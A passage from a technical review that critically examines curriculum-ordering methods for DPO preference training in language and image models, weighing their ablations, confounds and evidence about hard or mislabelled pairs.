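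Three people also compared the 8-billion-parameter models on 300 prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the diagonal curriculum to ordinary DPO on 58.3% of prompts and ordinary DPO on 27.0%. Against the gap-only curriculum, the diagonal won 51.7% and lost 32.3%. The remaining prompts were ties. The paper says it excluded ties from the percentages, but the figures add up to 100% only if ties are included. Without ties, the diagonal won 61.5% of the comparisons with the gap-only curriculum, well above what chance would explain for this particular pair of models.

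Human judges matter here because GPT-4 both rated the training pairs and judged the main tests. Building the grid with ArmoRM's ratings instead of GPT-4's lowered the MT-Bench score only slightly, from 8.48 to 8.45.

The curriculum's advantage over ordinary DPO was largest on difficult material. The win rate rose by 4.2 points in the easiest cell of the grid and 12.8 in the hardest. On MT-Bench, mathematics improved by 0.73 and writing by 0.36. If the curriculum worked only by weakening the influence of hard pairs, one might expect the smallest gains on difficult material, unless those pairs had been harming the model.

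### Stronger evidence for order

The most useful part of the study is the run that assigns pairs to stages at random but keeps the same nine stages, mixing between stages and rule for refreshing the reference model. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who sorted whole datasets, Li and colleagues sorted individual pairs from a single dataset. They also tried five random assignments and repeated the comparison on a second dataset.

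On Llama 3, the random stages averaged 8.08 on MT-Bench and the best fixed grid order averaged 8.48, a difference of 0.40 that is far larger than the spread between seeds. Training in stages with reference refreshes is therefore not enough to produce the gain. The gap-only curriculum also beat the random stages, by 0.20, although Li and colleagues don't say how many stages it used.

Training in random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because random stage boundaries create abrupt changes in the data. That is unlikely, because random groups of about 7,000 pairs have nearly the same mix of prompts and answers. The refreshes or the extra passes over recent pairs are more plausible causes.

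The control still doesn't rule out several other explanations. It uses the same rule for refreshing the reference, but if easy pairs move the model faster, an easy-first run might refresh earlier or more often, which would let the model move further from its starting point. The learning rate also falls along a cosine curve, so the ordered runs take smaller steps on the hard pairs than the random runs do. Li and colleagues didn't test a hard-first order, so the comparison shows that their easy-first orders beat random ones, but not that the direction matters.

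Tuning may also have widened the difference. The published settings are the ones that scored best on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard with the wider-gaps-first order. Changing the refresh threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered that order's MT-Bench score by 0.13, and removing the mixing between stages lowered it by 0.10. The paper mentions no separate tuning for random stages.

### Does less noise in the gradient explain the gain?

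Li and colleagues justify the two measures by the noise in DPO's updates. The gradient of a pair is a weight $w$ times a direction $g$. If the two are independent, the variance of the gradient over a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\text{Var}[\hat G]=\frac{1}{B}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\text{Var}[g]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert g\rVert^2\bigr]\,\text{Var}[w]\Bigr)$$

where $\text{Var}[g]$ adds up the variances of all the components of $g$. Li and colleagues attribute the first term to complex prompts, for which the model's probabilities are unreliable, and the second to close pairs, for which they expect the weights to vary widely. A curriculum that sorts by only one measure would then leave the other source of noise untouched.

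The formula is correct if weight and direction are independent, but that assumption is doubtful. Li and colleagues infer that the two are nearly independent from the low correlation between prompt complexity and reward gap. Those are labels attached to the pairs, and a low correlation between them doesn't show that weight and direction, which are computed from the same model and the same answers, are independent.

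The claim about close pairs has a clearer problem. Li and colleagues say that the margins of these pairs fluctuate around zero, so their weights range from near 0 to near 1. But margins near zero give weights near one half. For example, margins between −0.2 and 0.2 give weights between 0.45 and 0.55. The weights vary widely only when the margins do, and at the start of training the second term is zero.

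Their measurements do not settle the matter, because the table that reports them is ambiguous. It gives the variance of the gradient's size for each cell of the grid, in units of $10^{-4}$:

| | Low distinguishability | Middle | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Medium prompts | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| Complex prompts | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

Gradient variance in the table rises with prompt complexity, as the theory predicts, but it also rises with distinguishability. High distinguishability means a wide reward gap, so the clearest pairs would have the noisiest gradients, which contradicts the theory. The table supports the theory only if its columns show the difficulty rank, where 3 means the narrowest gaps.

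The literal reading could be right, since two very different answers could easily produce larger and more varied gradients than two similar ones. If so, an easy-first curriculum would start with the noisiest pairs at any given level of complexity. Whichever reading is right, the figures combine weight and direction, so they cannot show that each measure controls a separate source of noise.

Sorting also moves gradient variation from within batches to between stages rather than removing it. Pairs in the same cell may have more similar gradients, but their average then differs from the average over the whole dataset. The better scores may be real, but the variance argument does not explain them.

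### Other schedules that respond to the model

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) let the model influence the selection of individual pairs. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, they train a small scheduler alongside the language model. For each batch of 64 pairs, the scheduler uses the language model's internal representations to predict how useful each pair will be, and keeps 32 for the update. The scheduler learns from a score that is higher when the loss on the next batch is lower. The score is also higher for pairs with a wide implicit margin and for pairs whose chosen answer has a low probability under the model.

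| Run | Mistral, length-controlled win rate | Llama 3, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| Random half of each batch | 25.2 | 37.5 |
| Half chosen by the scheduler | 33.6 | 42.2 |

The random-half control shows that smaller batches alone did not help. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the choice has to adapt during training. On the same Llama 3 model, they ran the method of Gao and colleagues, which ranks all pairs by validation loss beforehand and drops the hardest half. It reached a win rate of 41.7%, practically the same as the scheduler's 42.2%, but took at least six hours in total compared with the scheduler's 2.4. Applying the scheduler to the half that the fixed ranking had kept raised the win rate to 46.5%, so the two kinds of selection may complement each other.

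To motivate the scheduler, Huang and colleagues tracked 16 pairs during one run and found that their relative losses changed as the model learned. This is consistent with the stable ranking that Gao and colleagues found, because pairs can reach the learned threshold in much the same order in every run even if their losses cross during training.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use the model to rank the pairs but let the clock set the pace. Their pairs have a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Before training, the model answers each prompt, and a pair counts as easy if that answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training then draws from a growing pool. At step $t$ of $T$, the pool contains the easiest share

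$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

of the pairs, with $c_0=0.01$. After a quarter of the run, the pool holds half the pairs. The complete method divides the data into three stages of increasing difficulty, uses a growing pool within each, and refreshes the reference model between them.

They took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose earlier safety training had been removed, and trained each with three seeds. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over the models and three sets of test requests.

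| Order | Reference model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sorted, easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Three sorted stages, shuffled within each | Refreshed | 19.1% |
| Three sorted stages, growing pool within each | Refreshed | 9.9% |

The comparison of random and sorted runs is better controlled than most, because both use the same pairs, the same number of steps and a fixed reference model. Sorting lowered the harmful rate for all nine combinations of model and test set. But on held-out pairs from the training data, the two runs ranked the answers about equally well.

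The larger gain from the growing pool may also come from training less on hard pairs, which join the pool late. If $d$ is a pair's place in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the pair appears about $2(1-d)$ times as often as an average pair. Over the five passes that Kumar, Smith and Yadav used, the easiest pair in the single growing pool appears about ten times, while a pair in the hardest tenth appears about 0.5 times on average. The method therefore comes close to dropping the hardest pairs, and its results cannot separate that effect from the effect of order.

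Some schedules adapt to the model's progress on whole categories of data. *GEAR* (2025), a DPO curriculum for generating hypotheses, uses preferences about format, consistency and diversity. It regularly measures the loss on each type and samples more often from the types that have recently improved. *SPARD* (2026) uses learning progress in reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of the reward objectives and the importance of the data. *CLewR* (2026), a method for machine translation, instead restarts the easy-to-hard order during training.

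*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) uses simulated robots to test CurriPO, a method that orders reward targets instead of preference pairs. Each simulated user has a reward model for how the robot should move. CurriPO trains a policy for one user, saves it, and uses the saved policies as starting points for others. The next user it chooses is the worst-served among those for whom some saved policy already works reasonably well. In a task with 12 users who wanted different running speeds, average satisfaction was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. CurriPO picks the hardest target within reach, while the rule from Li and colleagues picks the one that has just improved most. That difference could be tested in DPO, though this experiment provides little evidence about sorting preference pairs.

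## How does the schedule work for image generators?

In most of the language-model experiments, the reference model, the learning rate or both changed along with the order of the pairs. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) tested an easy-to-hard schedule, Curriculum DPO, on image generators with a fixed reference model and a constant learning rate. It scored higher than ordinary DPO in every comparison they report. But Curriculum DPO may also leave out the closest pairs, and they did not measure how much that contributes to the higher scores.

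### DPO without answer probabilities

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training images. Consistency models are faster because they learn to predict the finished image from any point in this process. Croitoru and colleagues used a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 steps per image, and a consistency model, the Latent Consistency Model (LCM), with 8.

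DPO needs the probability of each answer, and a diffusion model has no practical way to compute the probability of an image. An earlier adaptation, Diffusion-DPO, uses the error in predicting the noise instead. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error of the model in training on a noisy version of image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the error of the reference model. The implicit margin becomes

$$m=\beta T\,\bigl(\,[e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)-e_\theta(x_w)]-[e_{\text{ref}}(x_l)-e_\theta(x_l)]\,\bigr)$$

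where $x_w$ is the chosen image, $x_l$ the rejected one and $T$ the number of noise levels. The margin measures how much more training has reduced the error on the chosen image than on the rejected one. The loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$. For consistency models, Croitoru and colleagues replaced the noise error with the distance between the trained model's output and the reference model's output one step further along.

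### From ranked images to groups of pairs

For each prompt, the generator makes up to 500 images, and a reward model scores and ranks them. Any two images with different scores can form a preference pair, and pairs far apart in the ranking count as easy. With $M$ images and $B$ groups, group $k$ contains the pairs whose rank distance $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{(M-1)(B-k)}{B}<d\le\frac{(M-1)(B-k+1)}{B}$$

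Suppose there are seven images, I1 to I7 from best to worst, and three groups.

| Group | Rank distance | Number of pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 5 or 6 | 3 | I1–I7, I2–I7 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 7 | I1–I5, I3–I6 |
| 3 (hard) | 1 or 2 | 11 | I1–I2, I4–I6 |

Training starts on the three easy pairs, then draws at random from the first ten, and finally from all 21. Easy pairs stay in the pool as harder ones are added, unlike in Curri-DPO.

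The formula produces groups of unequal size, although Croitoru and colleagues state that the groups are equal. Each group covers an equally wide range of rank distances, but there are many more ways to pick two images close together in rank than two far apart. For example, with 500 images and five groups, each prompt has 124,750 possible pairs, of which 4% fall in the easiest group and 36% in the hardest.

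The experiments used five groups but sorted pairs by reward gap rather than rank distance, which avoided problems with unevenly spread scores and meant that group sizes depended on the scores. Training introduced the first four groups one at a time, with 400 steps after each, and drew on the whole pool for the remaining 8,400 of its 10,000 steps. The schedule is therefore closer to a short easy-first warm-up than to a full sort. If the groups had followed rank distance, the hardest one would have supplied 30% of the pairs drawn, compared with 36% in a shuffled run.

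### The minimum distance

Croitoru and colleagues also describe a minimum difference between the two images in a pair. Pairs below this minimum are excluded from training, because the reward model's ranking of two nearly equal images may reflect its biases or noise in the data. In the seven-image example, a minimum rank distance of 2 would remove the six pairs of neighbours, more than half of the hard group. Among 500 images, a minimum distance of 50 would remove about 19% of all pairs.

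With such a threshold, the method excludes some pairs as well as ordering the rest. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value, and the lowest limit in the formula is 0, which excludes only exact ties. The experiments therefore either used an unreported threshold or excluded almost no pairs.

The difference matters because the order affects only the first 1,600 steps, while a threshold would affect all 10,000. Croitoru and colleagues describe ordinary DPO as drawing on every possible pair. If their baseline did so and Curriculum DPO did not, excluding pairs could account for much of the gain. They considered it redundant to test the limits of the groups separately, since the number of groups determines them. The number of groups does determine the boundaries between groups, but it would not determine a separate minimum.

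The automatic tests would also be a poor way to judge the threshold, because the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the results. If a generator learned the reward model's biases from very close pairs, its score would rise, so showing the harm would require human ratings.

### Three tasks and their results

The three tasks each had their own reward model:

- **Text alignment:** the vision-language model LLaVA writes a caption for the image, and Sentence-BERT, a model that compares the meaning of texts, measures how close the caption is to the prompt.
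- **Aesthetics:** the LAION Aesthetics Predictor estimates how people would rate the image's appearance.
- **Human preference:** HPSv2, a model trained on images that people had ranked, scores the image.

Croitoru and colleagues compared Curriculum DPO with ordinary DPO and with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. The table shows average scores over three runs on simple prompts about 45 animals, such as "a dog riding a bike".

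| Run | Stable Diffusion: text | Aesthetics | Preference | LCM: text | Aesthetics | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.680 | 5.52 | 0.278 | 0.724 | 6.05 | 0.291 |
| DDPO | 0.763 | 5.82 | 0.285 | 0.749 | 6.37 | 0.295 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.761 | 5.71 | 0.283 | 0.750 | 6.47 | 0.299 |
| Curriculum DPO | 0.770 | 5.82 | 0.286 | 0.755 | 6.64 | 0.324 |

The curriculum's benefit varies a lot. For text alignment with Stable Diffusion, it adds about a ninth as much improvement as ordinary DPO had already made. For human preference with LCM, it adds three times as much as ordinary DPO did.

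Croitoru and colleagues report p-values below 0.005 for the differences between the two methods. If the spreads they give are standard deviations across the three runs, the text-alignment gain for LCM is only about 1.3 standard errors. In that case, the significance test probably compared individual images, which ignores the variation between training runs.

The curriculum also scored highest on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, although Stable Diffusion's preference score rose only from 0.2672 to 0.2681, well within the spread. The DrawBench tests used new images but the same prompts as training. Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of prompts and images, has separate test prompts. On these, Stable Diffusion's text-alignment score rose from 0.533 to 0.541, and its other two scores also rose.

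Nine collaborators, relatives and friends of the researchers also rated images from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had made them. Their ratings agreed only moderately.

| Run | Stable Diffusion: text | Aesthetics | LCM: text | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.28 | 3.51 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| DDPO | 2.98 | 3.45 | 2.81 | 2.77 |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.82 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
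| Curriculum DPO | 3.18 | 3.66 | 3.44 | 3.01 |

People's ratings favour the curriculum more clearly than the automatic scores do. Ordinary DPO raised Stable Diffusion's score from the aesthetics predictor, but people liked the images much less than those the model made before DPO. Most of the curriculum's 0.75-point lead over ordinary DPO in people's ratings on this task comes from avoiding that decline. The generator may have learned the predictor's biases, which would explain why the score rose while the ratings fell. If so, leaving out the closest pairs may have helped. Starting with easy pairs could also have prevented the decline, and the study has no run that separates the two effects.

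### What the ablations leave open

Croitoru and colleagues varied the number of groups from three to seven and the length of the early stages from 100 to 500 steps. Every setting got a higher preference score than the original LCM, and stages of 300 or 400 steps did best. But the original LCM had no preference training, and ordinary DPO also beats it. The results show that the method works across these settings, but not that more groups make the order more useful.

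The number of images per prompt mattered more. With a tenth of the images, Curriculum DPO reached scores similar to ordinary DPO's and DDPO's. With five images per prompt, it still led ordinary DPO on DrawBench, but its lead in preference score was only 0.001.

None of the runs reversed the order or enlarged the pool with randomly chosen pairs on the same timetable. A run with random pairs would show whether the early stages help because their pairs are easy or because the model first trains on a small set. A run of ordinary DPO with the same minimum distance would measure the effect of excluding pairs below that distance. Without these controls, the experiments support the method as a whole but don't separate the effects of its parts. The reference model and learning rate stayed fixed, so changes in them can't explain the gains.

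### Letting the trainable part grow

Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Curriculum-DPO++*, which changes the model as well as the data during training. They argue that a model with a large trainable part can overfit the easy pairs at the start, while one with a small trainable part may fail to learn the hard pairs later. They therefore start with a small trainable part and enlarge it as the pairs get harder.

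Both versions of the method use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large network. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W'=W+CA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $h$ columns, then $C$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times h$. The number $r$ is the matrix rank, which is unrelated to an image's place in the ranking. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, LoRA trains only 8,000 weights at a matrix rank of 4 and 128,000 at 64.

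Curriculum-DPO++ doubles the matrix rank with each new group of pairs, up to a set maximum. The five ranks are 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 for LCM, and 6, 12, 16, 16 and 16 for Stable Diffusion. At each increase, the method copies the learned weights into the larger matrices, fills the new rows of $A$ with random numbers and sets the new columns of $C$ to zero. The new entries therefore contribute nothing to $CA$ at first, so the model can start using them without losing what it has learned.

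The method also trains more of the model's layers as it proceeds. Image generators of this type compress an image through a series of blocks, process it in a middle block and expand it again. Training starts with the middle block and its nearest neighbours, then adds one compressing and one expanding block with each new group of preference pairs.

Stable Diffusion reaches its final matrix rank after 800 of the 10,000 steps, and LCM after 1,600. Both models train at their final rank and on the full pool for at least the last 8,400 steps.

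### Did growth cause the gain?

Croitoru and colleagues tested the two kinds of growth separately in one setting, Stable Diffusion trained for aesthetics on DrawBench.

| Growing matrix rank | Growing set of layers | Aesthetics score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5.71 |
| Yes | No | 5.74 |
| No | Yes | 5.80 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.88 |

Adding layers gradually helped more than raising the matrix rank, and doing both improved the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. In another test, the complete method scored above 5.8 with every starting matrix rank tried. Since adding layers gradually reaches 5.80 on its own, starting with a small matrix rank seems less important.

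The comparison with the original method is less reliable. The score in the first row matches the 2024 result to four decimal places, so it probably comes from the earlier experiment. That experiment used a learning rate six times as high and a matrix rank of 8 for Stable Diffusion, whereas the new method ends at a rank of 16. Croitoru and colleagues say that they kept the final matrix rank the same, but their stated settings differ. Some of the improvement over the first row could come from these changes. The rows with growth presumably share the newer settings, and among them, adding layers gradually as well as growing the matrix rank scored 0.14 higher than growing the rank alone.

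Larger final matrices may also explain part of the largest reported gain. On the animal prompts, Curriculum-DPO++ increased Stable Diffusion's preference score from 0.286 to 0.333, about eleven times the increase from the original model to ordinary DPO. For LCM, whose final matrix rank stayed at 64, the increase on the same task was only 0.0004. For Pick-a-Pic, the paper prints identical figures for LCM and Stable Diffusion under both curriculum methods, presumably a copying error, so its Stable Diffusion results there are unusable.

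Even with matching settings, the ablation would not test the main idea, that the trainable part should grow in step with difficulty, because every run used the easy-to-hard data schedule. Testing it would require a run that enlarges the trainable part in the same way but draws pairs at random. If that run gained as much, the benefit of gradual unfreezing would not depend on the difficulty of the pairs.

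### Pairs without a reward model

Curriculum-DPO++ also has a variant that generates its own preference pairs. It produces the chosen image from the full prompt and the rejected image from a damaged version, in which some of the numbers that represent the prompt are set to zero. Training starts with 90% of the numbers set to zero and lowers that share by ten percentage points every 1,000 steps, down to 10%. The pairs get harder as the damage decreases, and the final 10% acts as a minimum distance between the two images.

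Training on artificial pairs raised Stable Diffusion's text alignment on the animal prompts from 0.680 to 0.747, most of the way to the 0.774 that the method reached with a reward model. LCM benefited much less, and its text alignment on DrawBench fell slightly, from 0.560 for the original model to 0.558. This variant was not also run with the pairs shuffled, so the results show that artificial pairs can work but not whether their order matters.

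### Why the results may not carry over to language models

Croitoru and colleagues leave language models to future work and suggest using prompt complexity or depth of reasoning to define the curriculum for them. One obstacle is that LoRA changes how much of a network training can adjust, but not the size of the network. If a preference pair depends on translating Japanese into Filipino, a model that barely knows either language may need more than a few extra trainable matrices. Growing the trainable part during fine-tuning therefore does not test the claim that some pairs are too hard for a language model of a given size. It could still help a language model avoid overfitting easy pairs, but testing that would require held-out pairs and a second run that starts with the trainable part at full size.

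## Are the hardest pairs beyond what the model can learn?

An easy-to-hard schedule assumes that a model can learn from the hard pairs once it reaches them. Gao and colleagues dispute this and drop the hardest pairs, which they think are beyond what a model of its size can learn.

Their experiments give good evidence that pairs with a high validation loss do harm. It is less certain that they do harm because they are too hard for the model to learn, since a wrong label or two nearly equal answers can also raise the loss.

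### Selective DPO

Their method, Selective DPO, puts a selection step in front of ordinary DPO:

1. Split the data at random into halves three times, and train a scoring model on each half, starting from the model that is to be improved.
2. Average each pair's three validation losses.
3. Sort the pairs and keep the easiest share, which was 50% for UltraFeedback.
4. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on the remaining pairs, from easy to hard.

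In the published code, *SelectiveDPO* by glorgao, the only meaningful change to the standard DPO trainer is to read the pairs in sequence instead of at random. The reference model stays fixed, so the results cannot come from updating it, as Curri-DPO's might.

Gao and colleagues suggest tuning the share of pairs to keep with an outside test such as AlpacaEval 2. They chose 50% based on models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 instructions, then reported their main results on the same instructions. They used a different judge for each step, but tuning on those instructions still gives Selective DPO a small advantage over methods that have no such share to tune.

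### Order against exclusion

The central experiment covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and two datasets, UltraFeedback and Argilla's mixture. Gao and colleagues trained each model for one pass in three ways:

- on all pairs in random order
- on all pairs from easy to hard
- on only the easiest pairs in random order (50% of UltraFeedback, 60% of Argilla's mixture).

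They used LoRA and three random seeds. They then used the reward model ArmoRM to compare each model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. They tuned the learning rate for the first kind of run and reused it for the other two, which, if anything, favours ordinary DPO.

On both datasets, all four models did better on the easier pairs. In the sorted runs, the win rate climbed and then fell as training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4% (presumably percentage points).

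Training on the easy pairs worked about equally well whether they were sorted or shuffled, so Gao and colleagues credit the gain mainly to leaving out the hard pairs, not to the order. However, the sorted results for the easy pairs appear to come from checkpoints partway through the sorted run on all pairs. If the learning rate fell linearly over that run, it was still above half its peak at the midpoint, while the shuffled run on the easy pairs had finished its decay. This difference could have hidden a small benefit from order.

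A fourth condition, training on a random half of the data, would have been useful to show that shorter training alone does not help. Other experiments provide this evidence. When Huang and colleagues trained on only a random half of each batch, their models did worse than with ordinary DPO.

### The gain over ordinary DPO

For the main benchmarks, Gao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and updated all the model's parameters, except in the row marked LoRA. WPO is a variant of DPO that gives some pairs more weight than others.

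| Run | Mistral: length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard | Llama 3: length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO, LoRA | 25.4 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 22.7 |
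| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO raises the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama 3. The length-controlled gains are smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points. On MT-Bench, the gains are only 0.1 and 0.3.

Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO but took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so some of the gap may come from tuning. When Huang and colleagues ran Selective DPO as a baseline for their scheduler, they found a length-controlled gain of only 1.4 points for Llama 3.

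The difference between the two kinds of win rate suggests that Selective DPO makes answers longer. Correcting for length raises both models' scores with ordinary DPO but slightly lowers them with Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long answers and suspect that a bias in the data is the cause.

The selection step could strengthen that bias, because scoring models that have learned to favour length give a high loss to pairs in which the shorter answer is rightly preferred. Dropping those pairs leaves a dataset in which the longer answer is preferred even more often. Comparing that rate in the kept and dropped halves would show whether this happens.

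### What the dropped half was teaching

These models seem to do worse on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when the hardest half of UltraFeedback is dropped from training. This suggests that they can learn from at least some of those pairs.

| Run | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.7 | 81.4 | 50.6 | 41.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30.4 | 82.8 | 54.8 | 44.4 |
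| Selective DPO | 14.5 | 80.4 | 48.8 | 43.7 |

Selective DPO scores below ordinary DPO for all four models. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's steep fall. Much of the mathematics was in the hard pairs, so the selection removed it. The model also often reached the right answer but wrote it conversationally, while the test requires a number in a fixed format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score from 14.5 to 28.6.

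The Llama 3 scores are harder to explain by a capacity limit. Training on all the pairs raised the model's mathematics score by 4.2 points, while training on only the easy half lowered it by 1.8. Llama 3 seems to have learned something from the hard pairs, even if only how to present an answer. The hard half of UltraFeedback probably contains both pairs that a model can learn from and pairs that harm it.

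### Could wrong labels explain the harm?

Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla's mixture, but this did not stop the drop for Mistral. The DPO weights show exactly how much this test can rule out.

A pair with margin $m$ has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. Reversing its label changes the sign of the margin, so the new weight is $\sigma(m)$, and the two weights always add up to 1. Count a pull towards the truly better answer as positive. Correcting a wrong label changes that pair's pull from $-\sigma(-m)$ to $+\sigma(m)$, an increase of exactly 1. Spoiling a right label lowers the pull by exactly 1. If a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, reversing all of them changes the average pull by

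$$w-(1-w)=2w-1$$

This is positive only if more than half the labels are wrong. (The calculation assumes that all the pairs' gradients are equally long and concern the same skill.)

Yet wrong labels can do net harm even when well under half of the labels are wrong, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Suppose that 40% of the hard pairs are clear cases with wrong labels and a margin of −2, and that the other 60% have right labels that the model hasn't learned, with a margin of 0. The wrong pairs have a weight of 0.88 and the right ones 0.50. The average pull toward the better response is then $0.6\times0.50-0.4\times0.88=-0.05$, so training on these pairs makes the model slightly worse. Reversing every label changes the pull to $0.4\times0.12-0.6\times0.50=-0.25$, about five times as harmful.

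In this example, wrong labels do net harm once they exceed 36%. With $\beta=0.01$, the margins are probably closer to zero, which moves the limit towards 50%. For example, a wrong margin of −0.4 gives a limit of 45%. So the test makes it unlikely that most of the hard labels were wrong, but a large minority could still account for some or all of the harm.

That minority could include the pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that these are 20–30% of pairs. If all of them were mislabelled and in the hardest 40%, they would make up half to three quarters of that group. Reversing the labels didn't help, so either such pairs also occur among the easier ones or the reward model is often wrong about them.

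Gao and colleagues ran the test only on Argilla's mixture, the cleaner of their two datasets. The hard pairs harmed performance more on UltraFeedback, a difference they link to that dataset's known labelling errors.

One of their baselines, label smoothing, trains the model as if every label had a 60% chance of being right. The length-controlled win rate barely changed, from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 17.7% for Llama 3. But smoothing assumes the same error rate for easy and hard pairs, so these results are weak evidence about whether the hard pairs are mislabeled.

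### Changes in the data and the learning rate

Hard pairs might also do harm because they differ from the easy ones, so that training on them makes the model forget what it has learned. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since mixing randomly drawn pairs into every batch did not prevent the drop. But hard pairs can contradict easy ones, and mixing them does not remove the contradiction.

One of the three hardest pairs in Argilla's mixture shows such a conflict. The prompt asks the model to add punctuation to a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer gives only the punctuated phrase, while the chosen answer adds a long description of the coast. But in the easiest pairs, the chosen answers are concise and the rejected ones ramble. Gao and colleagues list this shift in style, along with wrong labels and complex concepts, as a reason the hardest pairs are hard.

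The learning rate is a less likely explanation. If the drop came simply from too much training, a lower rate should have delayed it, but it did not.

The appendices list learning rates, batch sizes and values of $\beta$, but not how the learning rate changed during a run. If it fell linearly to zero after a short warm-up, the hardest 40% of the pairs in a sorted run received only about 18% of the total learning rate. A clear drop despite such small steps would mean these pairs are especially damaging. The same drop would be less remarkable if the rate was constant.

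### Do larger models benefit from harder pairs?

Wrong labels are the same for every model. If larger models can use pairs that harm smaller ones, the data alone can't be the whole explanation. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla's mixture, sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs for each size. They measured the win rate at points along each run, again with ArmoRM as the judge, and fitted a parabola:

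$$W(x)\approx a+bx-cx^2$$

Here $x$ is the share of the data used so far. The parabola peaks at $x^*=b/(2c)$, which Gao and colleagues call the sweet spot. The sweet spot averaged 64% of the data for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest.

This is the most direct evidence for the capacity claim, but in these runs a model that has seen more of the pairs has also trained for more steps. Argilla's mixture has about 7,000 pairs, so one pass takes about 110 updates if the batch size is 64, as in the other runs on this dataset. The smallest model would then peak after about 70 updates (64% of the pairs) and the largest after about 89 (81%). A larger model might simply need those 19 extra updates to reach its best performance.

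The learning rates might also have differed. Before DPO, Gao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on example conversations at four times the rate they used for the 14-billion one, but they don't list the rates for the two models' DPO runs. If those differed in the same way, the largest model would have learned more slowly. The Mistral test is evidence against this explanation, since a lower rate didn't delay the drop there, but Mistral is a different model.

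The fitted curve is another source of uncertainty. A parabola is symmetrical, so its peak depends on the shape of the whole run, not just on where the win rate was highest. Suppose two models improve steadily until they have seen 70% of the data, then decline, with one losing 60% of its gain by the end and the other 20%. The best-fitting parabola peaks at 65% for the first and 85% for the second. A difference like the one between 64% and 81% could therefore arise without any change in the best share of data.

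Even then, a later peak would mean that the hardest pairs harmed that model's performance less. The result could still reflect a real effect of size, but not necessarily that larger models learn more from hard pairs. A better test would train each model size on shuffled subsets, such as the easiest 60%, 80% and 100% of pairs, for the same number of updates. If larger models still did best with larger subsets, neither the number of updates nor the fitted curve could explain the difference.

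### Using a smaller model's ranking

If difficulty depends on capacity, a model should benefit most from a difficulty ranking produced by models of its own size. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that 3-billion-parameter models had ranked. It improved moderately, but slightly less than with a ranking from 7-billion-parameter models.

They also report that pairs easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one, and that pairs hard for a large model were usually hard for a smaller one. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because they counted the first 81% of pairs as easy for the largest model. The agreement on hard pairs is more informative, because only 36% of pairs counted as hard for the smallest model.

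These findings fit with those of Qi and colleagues, who concluded that pairs that are difficult for one model are generally difficult for others. A shared difficulty ranking is compatible with a capacity limit if larger models can learn more of the harder pairs. It would also arise if the hardest pairs were mislabelled or nearly tied.

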